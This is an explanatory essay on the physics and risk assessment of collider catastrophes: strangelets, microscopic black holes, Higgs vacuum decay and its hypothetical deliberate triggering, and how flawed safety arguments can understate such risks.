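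Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. The bound on the risk is 2 in 100 million for every ten years of running. Over 50 million such periods the risks could add up to about one, so the bound shows only that the Earth would probably not be destroyed early in the run. Kent told them about the error in January 2000.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues refined their calculations, removed the reassuring descriptions and acknowledged that every empirical bound could fail if strangelets had unlucky properties. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but was troubled by what happened outside the paper. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to tell the public about the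 changes, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. The theoretical argument was in both versions and needed no correction, but the calculations had not justified the numerical reassurance given to the public.

(Kent had made a slip of his own. The published version of his paper doubled the weakest of the lunar bounds, and he corrected it in 2015 after a reader queried the figure.)

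### Lead collisions at the LHC

The LHC also collides heavy lead nuclei, at about 30 times the energy of RHIC. Natural collisions become much rarer as the energy rises, so the evidence from supernovae is weaker. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 53,000. Over a similar ten years, that would raise their main bound on the risk to roughly one in a thousand. They recommended improving the limits or relying more on theory before the LHC ran.

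By 2008, several years of results from RHIC had strengthened the evidence for the theoretical argument. Ellis and colleagues reported that the particles RHIC produced matched a simple model in which they emerge from a hot source at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would break up at a far lower temperature, between ten billion and several tens of billions of degrees. Higher-energy collisions also left a lower concentration of the protons and neutrons that a strangelet would need. Both findings suggest that the LHC is less likely to make strangelets than RHIC was. RHIC's results also counted against a rival idea, in which a slowly cooling cloud of quarks sheds strange antiquarks and leaves an excess of strange quarks behind, because the cloud fell apart within about 10⁻²³ seconds.

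The new data also eased two of the doubts about the Moon. RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same furnace model described those collisions as well as it described gold collisions. The speeds of the particles RHIC measured were spread at least as widely as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed for strangelets. These were ordinary particles, so a critic can still suppose that strangelets behave differently, but strangelets would then have to be an exception to a pattern that holds for every kind of particle RHIC measured.

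### Black holes

Concentrating enough mass in a small enough space makes a black hole. Jaffe and colleagues estimated how close RHIC could come by assuming that all of a collision's energy was squeezed into the smallest plausible volume. On a scale where a black hole forms at 1, the result was 10⁻²². The LHC is more powerful, but under the standard theory of gravity it cannot make one either. To form a black hole, its collision energy would have to fit into a region about 10⁻⁵⁰ metres across, according to The Brighter Side of News' *CERN scientists find no evidence that the Large Hadron Collider created microscopic black holes*.

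The concern about black holes comes from theories in which space has extra dimensions too small to notice. Gravity would spread into them and become much stronger at very short distances. To form a black hole, an LHC collision might then only need to concentrate its energy in a region about 10⁻²⁰ metres across, which is achievable. The black hole could threaten the Earth only if it also failed to evaporate, stayed inside the planet and grew quickly. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, would also somehow have to have avoided being destroyed by similar black holes.

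Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes evaporate, giving off radiation and losing mass. Nobody has observed this directly, and *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) acknowledges that his original derivation used assumptions that are apparently invalid. Physicists have since derived the same result in several other ways. A more general argument doesn't depend on Hawking's calculation. If quarks can combine to make a black hole, then quantum mechanics allows the black hole to decay back into similar particles, and it would do so within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

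Physicists working on CMS, one of the LHC's main detectors, have searched for these decays in collisions recorded from 2016 to 2018. The Brighter Side of News reports that they found none, and ruled out black holes lighter than about 9.0 to 11.4 trillion electronvolts (TeV) in the models they tested. This makes it less likely that the LHC produces black holes that evaporate, but it is much weaker evidence about stable ones, because the physicists were looking for the burst of particles that a black hole releases as it decays.

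Giddings and Mangano then considered what stable black holes would do if the case for evaporation was wrong. Most of these black holes would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have made them too, and electrical forces would have stopped many of them inside the Earth and the Sun. Ellis and colleagues say that billions would have accumulated there by now, with no visible effect.

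A neutral black hole could pass through both. Giddings and Mangano argue that a stable black hole would be unlikely to become neutral, because the quantum process that would remove its charge is closely related to the one that would make it evaporate. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, are less sure. Evaporation depends on what happens at the black hole's edge, while the loss of charge takes place outside it, so a black hole that doesn't evaporate could conceivably still lose its charge. Giddings and Mangano covered this possibility by also analyzing the neutral case in full.

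**Slow growth.** A new black hole would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus and would rarely touch anything. Its growth rate would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to the ordinary one. Giddings and Mangano found that if this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the size of an atom), the black hole would take longer to grow than the Sun's remaining lifetime. That condition holds in every theory of this kind with seven or more dimensions of space and time. With only five or six, the distance could be larger and growth faster.

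**Dense stars.** White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole, and matter inside them would feed it quickly. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, these stars would have been destroyed long ago, but astronomers know of many that are more than a billion years old. Giddings and Mangano concluded from this that no stable black holes can exist in theories where gravity changes at distances beyond about 15 ångströms. Black holes would be dangerous to the Earth only if the change happened beyond 200 ångströms, so the evidence from stars covers every dangerous case.

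They also chose assumptions that worked against this conclusion. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star, and that the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes than protons would. They allowed for the magnetic fields of neutron stars, which deflect or slow many incoming cosmic rays. This makes the safety argument about black holes stronger than the lunar argument about strangelets, where a single pessimistic assumption could remove the bound.

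CERN's 2008 safety report takes its limits on black-hole growth from this paper. Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote both, so the report is not an independent check of the calculation.

### A collider seven times more powerful

In May 2026 CERN included the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a proposed machine 91 kilometres around, in its updated strategy for European particle physics. Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026) describes two stages. The first would collide electrons with their antiparticles at far lower energies than the LHC's, from about 2045 to 2070. The second would use the same tunnel to collide protons at 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's energy. Shortly before the May decision, Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain* reported that the first stage still lacked 4 billion Swiss francs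 in funding, and that China had put off a decision on a rival 100-kilometre collider until 2030.

Sokolov and Pshirkov set out to repeat Giddings and Mangano's LHC analysis for a 100 TeV collider, considering only black holes. They again assumed that black holes never evaporate. In theories with more than six dimensions, growth inside the Earth would still take longer than the lifetime of the solar system. Five-dimensional theories would be dangerous only if very finely adjusted, so Sokolov and Pshirkov concentrated on six dimensions.

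The survival of old white dwarfs could rule out charged black holes. A white dwarf would stop every charged black hole that cosmic rays made on its surface, and would then last less than 40,000 years. Astronomers observe white dwarfs older than that. These could have survived only if protons made up less than about 15 in a million of the relevant cosmic rays, and measurements show a far higher proportion.

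Neutral black holes were harder to exclude. The result depends on the Planck mass, which in these theories is the energy at which gravity becomes strong. If it is below 7.3 TeV, a heavy white dwarf with 1.2 times the Sun's mass would have captured at least one black hole in a billion years, so the survival of such stars rules these black holes out. Above 7.3 TeV, gravity is weaker at short range and black holes pass through the star more easily. Neutron stars could stop nearly all of them, but their magnetic fields keep the most energetic cosmic rays from reaching the surface, and too few black holes arrive from elsewhere in space to improve the limit. The collider could produce black holes if the Planck mass is up to about 14 TeV, so Sokolov and Pshirkov acknowledged "some loophole" between 7.3 and 14 TeV, where observations could not exclude stable, neutral black holes.

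This scenario is possible only if space has exactly the right number of extra dimensions, gravity becomes strong within a particular range of energies, and black holes lose their charge without evaporating. Most of the black holes produced would escape from the Earth, although Sokolov and Pshirkov found that the method used for the LHC had missed 30% to 50% of those that would stay. Their formulas imply that a trapped black hole would take more than two million years to consume the planet. They add that even in the speculative theories where a tiny black hole does not evaporate, it would start to do so once it had gained enough mass, and would then lose mass faster than it could gain it.

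Still, the LHC argument had no such gap, and unless new observations close it, a safety case for the 100 TeV machine would have to rely more on theory. Sokolov and Pshirkov suggest better measuring the composition of the most energetic cosmic rays, detecting very energetic neutrinos, or finding old neutron stars in the dense gas near the centre of the galaxy. Under CERN's current plan, astronomers have more than forty years to make these observations before the first protons collide at that energy.

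## Vacuum decay, and whether an advanced civilisation could trigger it

A strangelet or a black hole could destroy the Earth only by settling inside it, so the safety argument depended heavily on whether the Moon or a white dwarf was a fair comparison. Vacuum decay would have destroyed us if it had started even once, anywhere close enough for the bubble to have reached us by now. The whole observable universe therefore counts as evidence, and natural collisions have reached energies far above those of present colliders. It is much less clear what a civilisation could do with collisions that have never occurred in nature.

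### How a bubble grows or collapses

Fields fill empty space, and particles are disturbances in them. A vacuum is a state of these fields with no particles. Scientific American compares our vacuum to a boulder at the bottom of a valley, which rolls back if pushed a little way up the side. Our vacuum is false if a deeper valley lies beyond the hill.

The change would start as a small bubble. *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 online forum essay, compares this to opening a fizzy drink. The dissolved gas would have less energy as bubbles, but forming a bubble's surface takes energy. A very small bubble has a lot of surface for its volume, so it dissolves again.

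A bubble of true vacuum with radius *R* has this energy:

energy = 4π*R*²σ − (4/3)π*R*³ε

Here σ is the surface tension of the wall (its energy per unit of area), and ε is the energy that the decay releases per unit of volume. The cost grows with the square of the radius and the gain with the cube, so the cost wins at first. The energy stops rising where its rate of change is zero:

8π*R*σ − 4π*R*²ε = 0, so *R* = 2σ/ε

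A bubble at rest shrinks if it is smaller than a critical size and grows if it is larger. As it grows, the energy it releases drives its wall outward at nearly the speed of light.

| Radius (in units of σ/ε) | Energy (in units of σ³/ε²) | What a bubble at rest does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | Shrinks |
| 2 | 16.8 | Balances at the top of the barrier |
| 3 | 0 | Grows |
| 4 | −67 | Grows |

A bubble of radius 3σ/ε has no net energy, so it could appear from nothing without violating conservation of energy. Quantum mechanics allows this through tunnelling, in which a system gets past a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. The rate is proportional to e⁻ˢ, where *S* = 27π²σ⁴/2ε³ in the units particle physicists use. Doubling the surface tension σ makes *S* sixteen times larger. Physicists call a process with a factor like e⁻ˢ exponentially suppressed, and most of the dispute about triggering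 decay is over whether anyone could avoid this suppression.

These formulas assume that the wall is thin compared with the bubble. A Higgs bubble would have a thick wall, so its numbers come from other calculations, but whether it grows or collapses still depends on the balance between its surface and volume energies.

In 1980 the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated how gravity would affect such a bubble and found that its interior would collapse under its own gravity. This ruled out the possibility that the new vacuum would eventually support at least "some structures capable of knowing joy", as they put it in a passage that *Destroying the universe* reproduces. People outside the bubble would get almost no warning, because its wall would travel nearly as fast as any light it gave off. *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025) investigates whether particles from a growing bubble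 could reach an observer slightly before the wall does.

### Why our vacuum may be false

The best-studied candidate for a false vacuum involves the Higgs field, which gives other fundamental particles their mass. Physicists have measured how this field behaves near its present strength. To find out whether a lower-energy state exists, they extrapolate the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, to much stronger fields.

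At high strengths the energy of the field is roughly λ*h*⁴/4, where *h* is the field strength and λ measures how strongly Higgs bosons (the particles of the field) interact with each other. The value of λ changes with energy. A heavier Higgs boson makes it larger, while a heavier top quark (the heaviest known particle) lowers it as the energy rises. With the measured masses, λ turns negative at around 10¹⁰ GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts), roughly a million times the collision energy of the LHC. Beyond that point, a stronger field has less energy than the vacuum we live in.

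The measured masses put our vacuum close to the boundary between false and stable. Alessandro Strumia (2023) notes in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* that, within present uncertainties, the instability could begin at a much higher energy or not exist at all. The mass of the top quark matters most, and a collider that produced top quarks from electrons and their antiparticles could measure it more precisely. Even with a perfect measurement, the extrapolation would be uncertain, because unknown particles could change λ at any energy it covers.

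Silver (2026), in *An Empty Threat*, describes spontaneous decay of a false vacuum of this kind as improbable for times far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. In 2018 Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz calculated a lifetime of about 10¹³⁹ years and were 95% confident that it was more than 10⁵⁸ years.

### A thousand Higgs bosons at once

To start the decay on purpose, someone would have to push the Higgs field over the top of the barrier throughout a region wide enough that the energy released by its volume exceeds the energy needed to form its surface. Strumia calculated that the smallest sufficient disturbance would need about 500 joules, the energy of a ten-kilogram weight that has fallen five metres. The region would be roughly 10⁻²⁵ metres across, billions of times narrower than a proton. Inside it, about 1,000 Higgs bosons would have to overlap and act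 as a single wave.

Two particles could in principle carry 500 joules together, but their collision would almost never produce 1,000 Higgs bosons in phase. Strumia estimates that this outcome is suppressed by a factor of very roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10⁴³⁴, which is comparable to the suppression of spontaneous decay.

More collision energy does surprisingly little to help trigger vacuum decay. For a thin-walled bubble, Strumia confirmed an earlier result that the added energy can reduce the exponent to about 16% of its original value but no further. The energy gets the bubble over the barrier, but a few particles remain very unlikely to turn into a bubble. He argues that the reduction in the exponent mostly disappears for the Higgs field, but his argument uses simplified bubble shapes, which he concedes cannot capture the full problem.

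He also considered "Higgsplosion", the idea that collisions might produce large numbers of Higgs bosons far more readily than expected. The number of ways to produce *N* bosons grows enormously with *N*, and in some calculations this growth outweighs the suppression, but only where the method of calculation stops being reliable. In a later calculation that remains valid there, producing so many bosons was still exponentially suppressed.

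Heat would not help either. A hot fireball contains every kind of particle, and together they raise the barrier to decay, so decay stays suppressed at every temperature. Very dense matter also hinders decay, as *Destroying the universe* explains, because most particles get heavier as the Higgs field gets stronger, which makes it harder for the field to change.

### What cosmic rays have tested

Hut and Rees based their 1983 reassurance on collisions between cosmic rays. The number of collisions depends on how densely cosmic rays fill space, how large a target each one presents to another, and how much space and time our past light cone contains. This method gives an energy of about 10¹¹ GeV for the most energetic collision so far, several million times the energy of a collision at the LHC.

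This comparison avoids the difficulty that weakened the lunar evidence about strangelets, because a bubble of true vacuum would grow at nearly the speed of light however fast the colliding particles were moving. (A separate objection is that nobody could observe a universe in which the decay had already reached them.)

Strumia thinks the usual estimate leaves out most of the collisions. It assumes that cosmic rays are spread evenly through space, but they probably gain their energy in compact regions, where they would collide far more often. If they come from magnetars, neutron stars with extremely strong magnetic fields, the number of collisions could be 10³⁸ times higher, or even 10⁵⁹ times higher if most of the acceleration happens in the first seconds after the star forms. If they come from the surroundings of giant black holes in galaxies, the number could be a million to 10³⁵ times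 higher. His most generous assumptions give up to e¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁹, collisions near the energy where the Higgs field becomes unstable.

That is far too few to matter if each has a chance of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of triggering decay. It would be roughly enough for one decay if the reduction for thin walls applied in full to the Higgs field, so Strumia's theoretical case depends heavily on his less rigorous step.

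Collisions of many particles have been far rarer. Strumia estimates that, even in the most favourable case, each extra particle that has to arrive at the same place and time makes a collision about 10⁴⁵ times rarer at these energies. Given 10⁶⁹ collisions of two particles, there would have been 10²⁴ collisions of three and almost certainly none of four, let alone a thousand.

Cosmic rays give good evidence about any machine that collides particles two at a time, up to energies far above those currently planned, but no evidence about a device that collides a thousand particles at once, because such collisions have never occurred in nature.

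### Engineering the collision

The suppression comes from the difficulty of turning a few particles into many, so it would not apply if someone could prepare the right wave of Higgs bosons, which would contain enough particles from the start. Strumia simulated a spherical wave of about 1,000 bosons converging on a point. When the wave was slightly too weak, the field at the centre rose well past the barrier, but the resulting bubble dissolved. A slightly stronger wave produced a bubble that kept growing.

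He describes the machinery for this as unrealistic speculation. It would use at least a thousand colliders arranged around a central point. Each would smash muons (heavy relatives of the electron) into their antiparticles at about 10⁹ GeV to make Higgs bosons that fly toward the centre. *Destroying the universe* estimates that an accelerator for such beams would be about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The bosons would decay after travelling about 0.0004 millimetres, so every collision would have to happen within that distance of the centre.

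Muons also rarely make Higgs bosons. Even with beams focused as tightly as quantum mechanics allows, Strumia's formula gives about one boson for every 140 million encounters. With weaker beams, at energies close to the LHC's, the wave would need roughly 10²¹ Higgs bosons, and they would decay before reaching the centre.

*Destroying the universe* identifies a deeper problem with making the simulated wave from muon collisions. Each boson in the wave is spread over a whole spherical shell, and every part of it moves inward, whereas a collision between two muons makes a boson in one place, moving in one direction. Compensating with more collisions would fill the centre with debris, which would heat the field and stabilise it. The way to avoid this debris is to spread each muon over the shell too, and to link it to its partner so that both always arrive at the same spot. The essay calls preparing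 even one such pair "completely fantastical", and about a thousand pairs would have to arrive together.

Electron beams may be an easier way to trigger vacuum decay. In 2023 Strumia dismissed beams of ordinary particles because they would heat the vacuum, but in a 2026 update to the paper, Strumia reconsiders electrons that all spin in the same direction relative to their motion. Several beams would cross at one point and create an intense field, closely related to an electric field. This field would pull pairs of Higgs particles and antiparticles out of the vacuum, trap the particles and push the antiparticles away. Each trapped particle would make others more likely to join it, much as light builds up in a laser. The electrons would seldom hit one another, which would limit the heating.

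In his simulation, the Higgs field levelled off when the beam strength was 90 on his scale, but at 100 it eventually produced a growing bubble. The run at 100 used about 20 million electrons, each with millions of times the energy of a proton in the LHC. Their total energy was about 45 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric car batteries hold.

This result is preliminary. Strumia chose favourable beams, made several approximations, and found that factors of about two could change the outcome. He says that only a full computation could establish whether the method works. He also acknowledges using the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT to help with the new work. If the result holds up, an advanced civilisation would need to produce a few beams of enormous energy rather than a thousand perfectly matched quantum states, which seems much more achievable.

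Strumia also considers that someone might want to create a bubble to extract energy from the false vacuum, which would store vastly more than nuclear fuel. Beams pressing on the bubble from every side might in theory contain it during the extraction. In his example, the bubble would have to stay smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, a distance light crosses in less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a second. He accepts that nobody has shown such control to be possible.

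### Small black holes as seeds

A small black hole might trigger the decay of a false vacuum, much as a flaw in the side of a bottle helps bubbles form in a fizzy drink. Smaller black holes emit hotter Hawking radiation, and a hot enough one might produce a bubble with enough energy to go over the barrier, which would avoid the suppression of tunnelling through it.

According to Geller and Telem's *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (2026), Gregory, Moss and Withers concluded in 2014 that black holes of up to a billion Planck masses, or roughly 20 kilograms, might make the vacuum decay before they evaporated. Later papers applied this result to the Higgs field. If they are right and our vacuum is false, a single small black hole left over from the early universe should already have made it decay.

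Critics object that this treats a black hole as though it were surrounded by radiation at its own temperature. Real black holes radiate into colder surroundings, and the radiation thins out with distance. A bubble has to become much larger than a very small black hole before it can grow unaided, and the radiation is weak at that distance.

Recent calculations mostly support the critics. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds that a black hole makes decay only slightly easier. The effect is greatest at a particular mass and disappears for the smallest black holes, which had been thought the most dangerous. *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026) uses a calculation in three spatial dimensions to conclude that the claim that black holes are enough to trigger decay is "most likely incorrect", and extends that conclusion to the Higgs field.

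Geller and Telem explain what goes wrong, using simplified fields and thin-walled, spherical bubbles. A small black hole can produce a bubble whose wall moves outward extremely fast, but the wall quickly radiates away most of its energy. Around a very small black hole, too little energy remains for the bubble to cross the barrier. Larger black holes let the bubble keep enough energy but are too cool to produce many energetic ones. Black holes of intermediate size can substantially reduce the exponent in the decay rate. For a wall one-thousandth as thick as the critical radius, their formula reduces the exponent to about a quarter of its original value, so a factor of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would become e⁻²⁵⁰, which is enormously larger but still leaves the decay exponentially suppressed.

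*The Signals of Doomsday I* still assumes that small black holes could make the Higgs field decay within the present lifetime of the universe. *Vacuum Decay and Baryogenesis Associated with Primordial Black Holes at Finite Temperature* (2026) finds that black holes about the size of the bubble may significantly reduce the exponent that suppresses decay. Geller and Telem studied only much smaller black holes, so both results can be true. A reduced exponent is also a much weaker claim than decay without suppression.

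Astronomers could settle whether small black holes trigger vacuum decay by detecting one as it evaporates. It would pass through every smaller size as it shrank, so our survival would show that none of those sizes triggers decay. Nobody has confirmed such a detection, and there may be no small black holes to find.

A civilisation that wanted to make its own black hole could try colliding two particles at the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity becomes as important as the other forces. An accelerator built with existing methods would have to be nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* imagines an advanced civilisation shrinking it to the size of the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the solar system. The particles would still almost always miss each other, so *Destroying the universe* concludes that even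 a few collisions would seem to require engineering on the scale of a galaxy. It is also unclear whether two particles at exactly this energy would make an ordinary black hole.

### What the experts answered

The 20 respondents to the survey by Stone and colleagues gave widely differing answers, which the averages don't show. The question about technology covered decay triggered either accidentally or deliberately.

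| | Low answers | Middle answers | High answers | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our vacuum is false | 7 gave 0–10% | 6 gave 50% | 7 gave 70–95% | 45.6% |
| Technology could trigger decay if it is | 11 gave 0% | 1 gave 10%, 1 gave 50% | 5 gave 90–100% | 18.8% |

The second mean does not match the answers. Five answers of at least 90%, together with the 10% and the 50%, give a mean of at least 25.5% across 20 people. Even a correct mean would be a poor summary, because hardly anyone gave an answer near it. In *Vacuum Decay*, the survey team's forum post, the mean rises to 36.3% among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own judgement highly. With so few people, one or two answers could account for much of that difference.

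The respondents mostly agreed about the physics that bears on whether the vacuum is false. In 14 of the 20 explanations, they accepted that the Standard Model predicts a false vacuum, and nearly all of these respondents added that the model is probably wrong, or unreliable, at such high energies. Some concluded that its prediction was probably wrong too, some chose 50% as a way of declining to answer, and others relied on the best theory available.

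They disagreed more deeply about whether technology could trigger decay. Four of those who answered 0% argued that if decay could be triggered, it would have happened already, either in the heat of the early universe or in some natural event since. Three thought that the energy needed was too high or that quantum field theory did not allow it, and two thought that an experiment could act only locally and would not affect the Higgs vacuum. The five who gave 90% or more argued that a determined civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything the laws of physics permit. They suggested using particle accelerators with the radius of the Sun, or artificial black holes.

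Strumia's work weakens both positions. Not every possible trigger has been tested in nature, because a thousand particles have never come together naturally at these energies, and the heat of the early universe would have protected the vacuum. But a state that the laws of physics permit may still be impossible to prepare with existing particles and forces. The Higgs wave may be an example. Whether the electron beams are another depends on an unfinished calculation.

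The people who replied may not be typical. Scientists in China could not open the online form, and some physicists declined to take part because they feared alarming headlines. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give lower figures, probably without realising it. One wrote that the survey "just reminds me of people who claimed" that CERN would make a black hole to swallow the Earth. Physicists who find the whole idea silly had little reason to answer, which could bias the figures upward. Because the views of the 85 researchers who did not reply are unknown, the survey is more useful for the arguments it collected than for its averages.

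### A forum estimate of 25%

*Destroying the universe* gives its own estimate of the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. The author appears to know theoretical physics well but admits to lacking the expertise to assess the black hole papers in detail. The estimate is one person's judgement, and it has two parts.

For the Higgs field, the author gives a 70% chance that the vacuum is false. If it is, there is a 10% chance that a civilisation could prepare the necessary Higgs wave. There is also a 20% chance that small black holes trigger decay and, if they do, a 30% chance that a civilisation could make them:

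0.7 × (0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.11, which the essay rounds to 10%

The other part concerns quantum gravity, the unknown theory that would unite gravity with quantum mechanics. String theory, one attempt at it, predicts a vast number of possible vacuums, nearly all of them false. The author gives an 80% chance that ours is false in this separate way, and a 20% chance that a civilisation could then make it decay:

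0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16

If the two parts are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is:

1 − (0.89 × 0.84) = 0.25

The larger part is also more speculative. The author gives the 20% only "if forced to guess" and knows of nobody who has studied in detail how such a decay might start. Most of the probability in the smaller part comes from the Higgs wave, which the essay describes as basically impossible to engineer. The 10% is therefore mostly an allowance for methods nobody has thought of. Strumia's electron beams, which the essay does not discuss, are one reason to make that allowance.

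Multiplying the survey's two reported means gives a lower figure, about 9%. This is only a rough comparison, because the same people may have given high or low answers to both questions. Neither number directly measures anything about the world, and an estimate of a few per cent or 40% would not contradict any established result.

### How much of a colonised universe would be lost

Even if a civilisation triggered vacuum decay, it would not destroy the whole universe. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so light that leaves a galaxy today can reach only galaxies within a certain distance, and a bubble can go no further. *Destroying the universe* uses this limit in a simple model of a civilisation that spreads from one galaxy to all the others within reach.

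In the simplest version, settlers travel at the speed of light, and each newly settled galaxy has the same small chance of triggering decay immediately. If the greatest reachable distance is 1, a bubble that starts at distance *d* from home can travel only 1 − *d*, because settlers take time to get there. A galaxy is therefore lost if the distance from home to some trigger, plus the distance from that trigger to the galaxy, is less than 1. Every trigger that could destroy the galaxy lies within an ellipsoid with home at one focus and the galaxy at the other.

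For a galaxy at distance *x*, this ellipsoid fills (1 − *x*²)/8 of the reachable volume. If *N* is the number of triggers expected in the whole volume, the galaxy survives with this probability:

e^(−*N*(1 − *x*²)/8)

Averaging over all the galaxies gives the share that survives. When *N* is large, it is close to 12/*N*.

| Expected triggers | Share of galaxies that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
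| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% |

One trigger usually does limited damage because most galaxies lie far from home, and by the time settlers reach them a bubble has little distance left to cover. A trigger in the home galaxy at the very start would destroy everything within reach. The expected number also adds up quickly. With a billion galaxies, a chance of only one in ten million for each would produce 100 triggers and destroy nearly nine-tenths of what people had settled. (The model leaves out any attempt by the colonies to restrain one another.)

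Most of the survivors are on the frontier, where settlers can stay ahead of any bubble behind them if they travel fast enough. A bubble moves at nearly the speed of light, so slower settlers have to rely on the delay between settling a galaxy and triggering decay there. If they are too slow for that delay to protect them, bubbles eventually catch even the outermost colonies, and the surviving share falls exponentially as triggers become more common. If each new colony took a million years to trigger decay, the settlers would have to travel at more than about 99.99% of the speed of light to stay ahead.

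## Why calculations and past survival leave the risk loosely bounded

A laboratory deciding whether to start a collider, or a distant colony deciding whether to build Strumia's beams, can judge the danger by calculating the probability of disaster or by pointing to earlier experiments that did no harm. A calculation can produce a probability as small as 10⁻³⁵, but that number is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. A record of harmless experiments depends less on theory, but it would have to be extremely long to exclude even a risk of one in a million.

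### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. People who want to know the risk they face also have to allow for argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind the figure is wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

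P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X given A, and it is the only one of these quantities that the report supplies. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000. Almost all of the risk comes from the second half of the formula, so a more precise calculation would hardly help. If the report's figure had been one in a trillion, or zero, the total would still be about one in a million.

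If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in the report could mean that the probability is much higher, but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that for middling probabilities, a flaw could just as easily mean that the report had overstated the risk. Correcting for possible flaws also matters much less for ordinary dangers. The correction might turn a 10% risk into 10.001%, and an extra one in a million chance of a house fire would not justify a second report.

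### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation, each of which can fail. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer uses a theory of gravity and a model to calculate the asteroid's path. The model specifies where the asteroid is, how fast it is moving and which other bodies to include. The argument is sound only if the theory and model are good enough for the purpose and the calculation is correct. If each part has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the whole argument has about a three in a thousand chance of failing.

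A calculation can be wrong because the theory behind it is incomplete. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody knew at the time that radioactive decay also heats the planet, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

A calculation can be wrong because its model leaves something out, even when the theory is understood. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb of 1954 was far more powerful than its designers had predicted. They were experts in a hard science who understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high, but their model ignored how the lithium-7 in the bomb would react. According to Ord and colleagues, the lithium-7 supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

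Calculations can contain errors that go unnoticed. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. Programmers used a standard search routine in Java for nine years before anyone found an error that appeared only with very large lists.

How often arguments fail is harder to measure. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. In one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even this may understate the rate of serious errors, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of the drug administrations that researchers checked. Ord and colleagues therefore think a reasonable guess is one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature*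 and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

None of these figures comes from safety reviews in physics. Collider reviewers have more time than ward nurses and are probably better at arithmetic. Ord and colleagues allow for this but doubt that it makes reviewers many orders of magnitude more reliable.

They apply the idea to the roughly 30-step argument from exploding stars that Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used for RHIC. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues say that this overshadows the paper's bound on the risk of disaster, 2 in a billion per year. But the risk added by a possible error also depends on how likely a disaster would be if the argument were wrong. The added risk would match the paper's bound only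 if that likelihood were about one in 1.5 million per year. That is still a very small chance, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that the true one is smaller without another argument for safety.

### A black-hole assurance that later theory undermined

Theory failed in this way in the debate over colliders. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson describes how the Brookhaven reviewers dismissed black holes in 1999. Their rough estimate for RHIC fell so far short of what a black hole would require that they thought it "pointless to attempt refinements", and they called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Even Francesco Calogero, a physicist who criticised how his colleagues had handled strangelets, thought simple calculations definitely excluded black holes.

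The earlier calculations that ruled out black holes at colliders had all assumed that space has three dimensions. The estimate for RHIC was 22 orders of magnitude below the threshold for making one. In 2002, as Physics World reports, Steven Giddings suggested that the argument might not hold if space has extra dimensions, which could allow the LHC to make black holes. Even a margin as large as RHIC's, which protects against almost any mistake in applying a theory, doesn't help if the theory is wrong.

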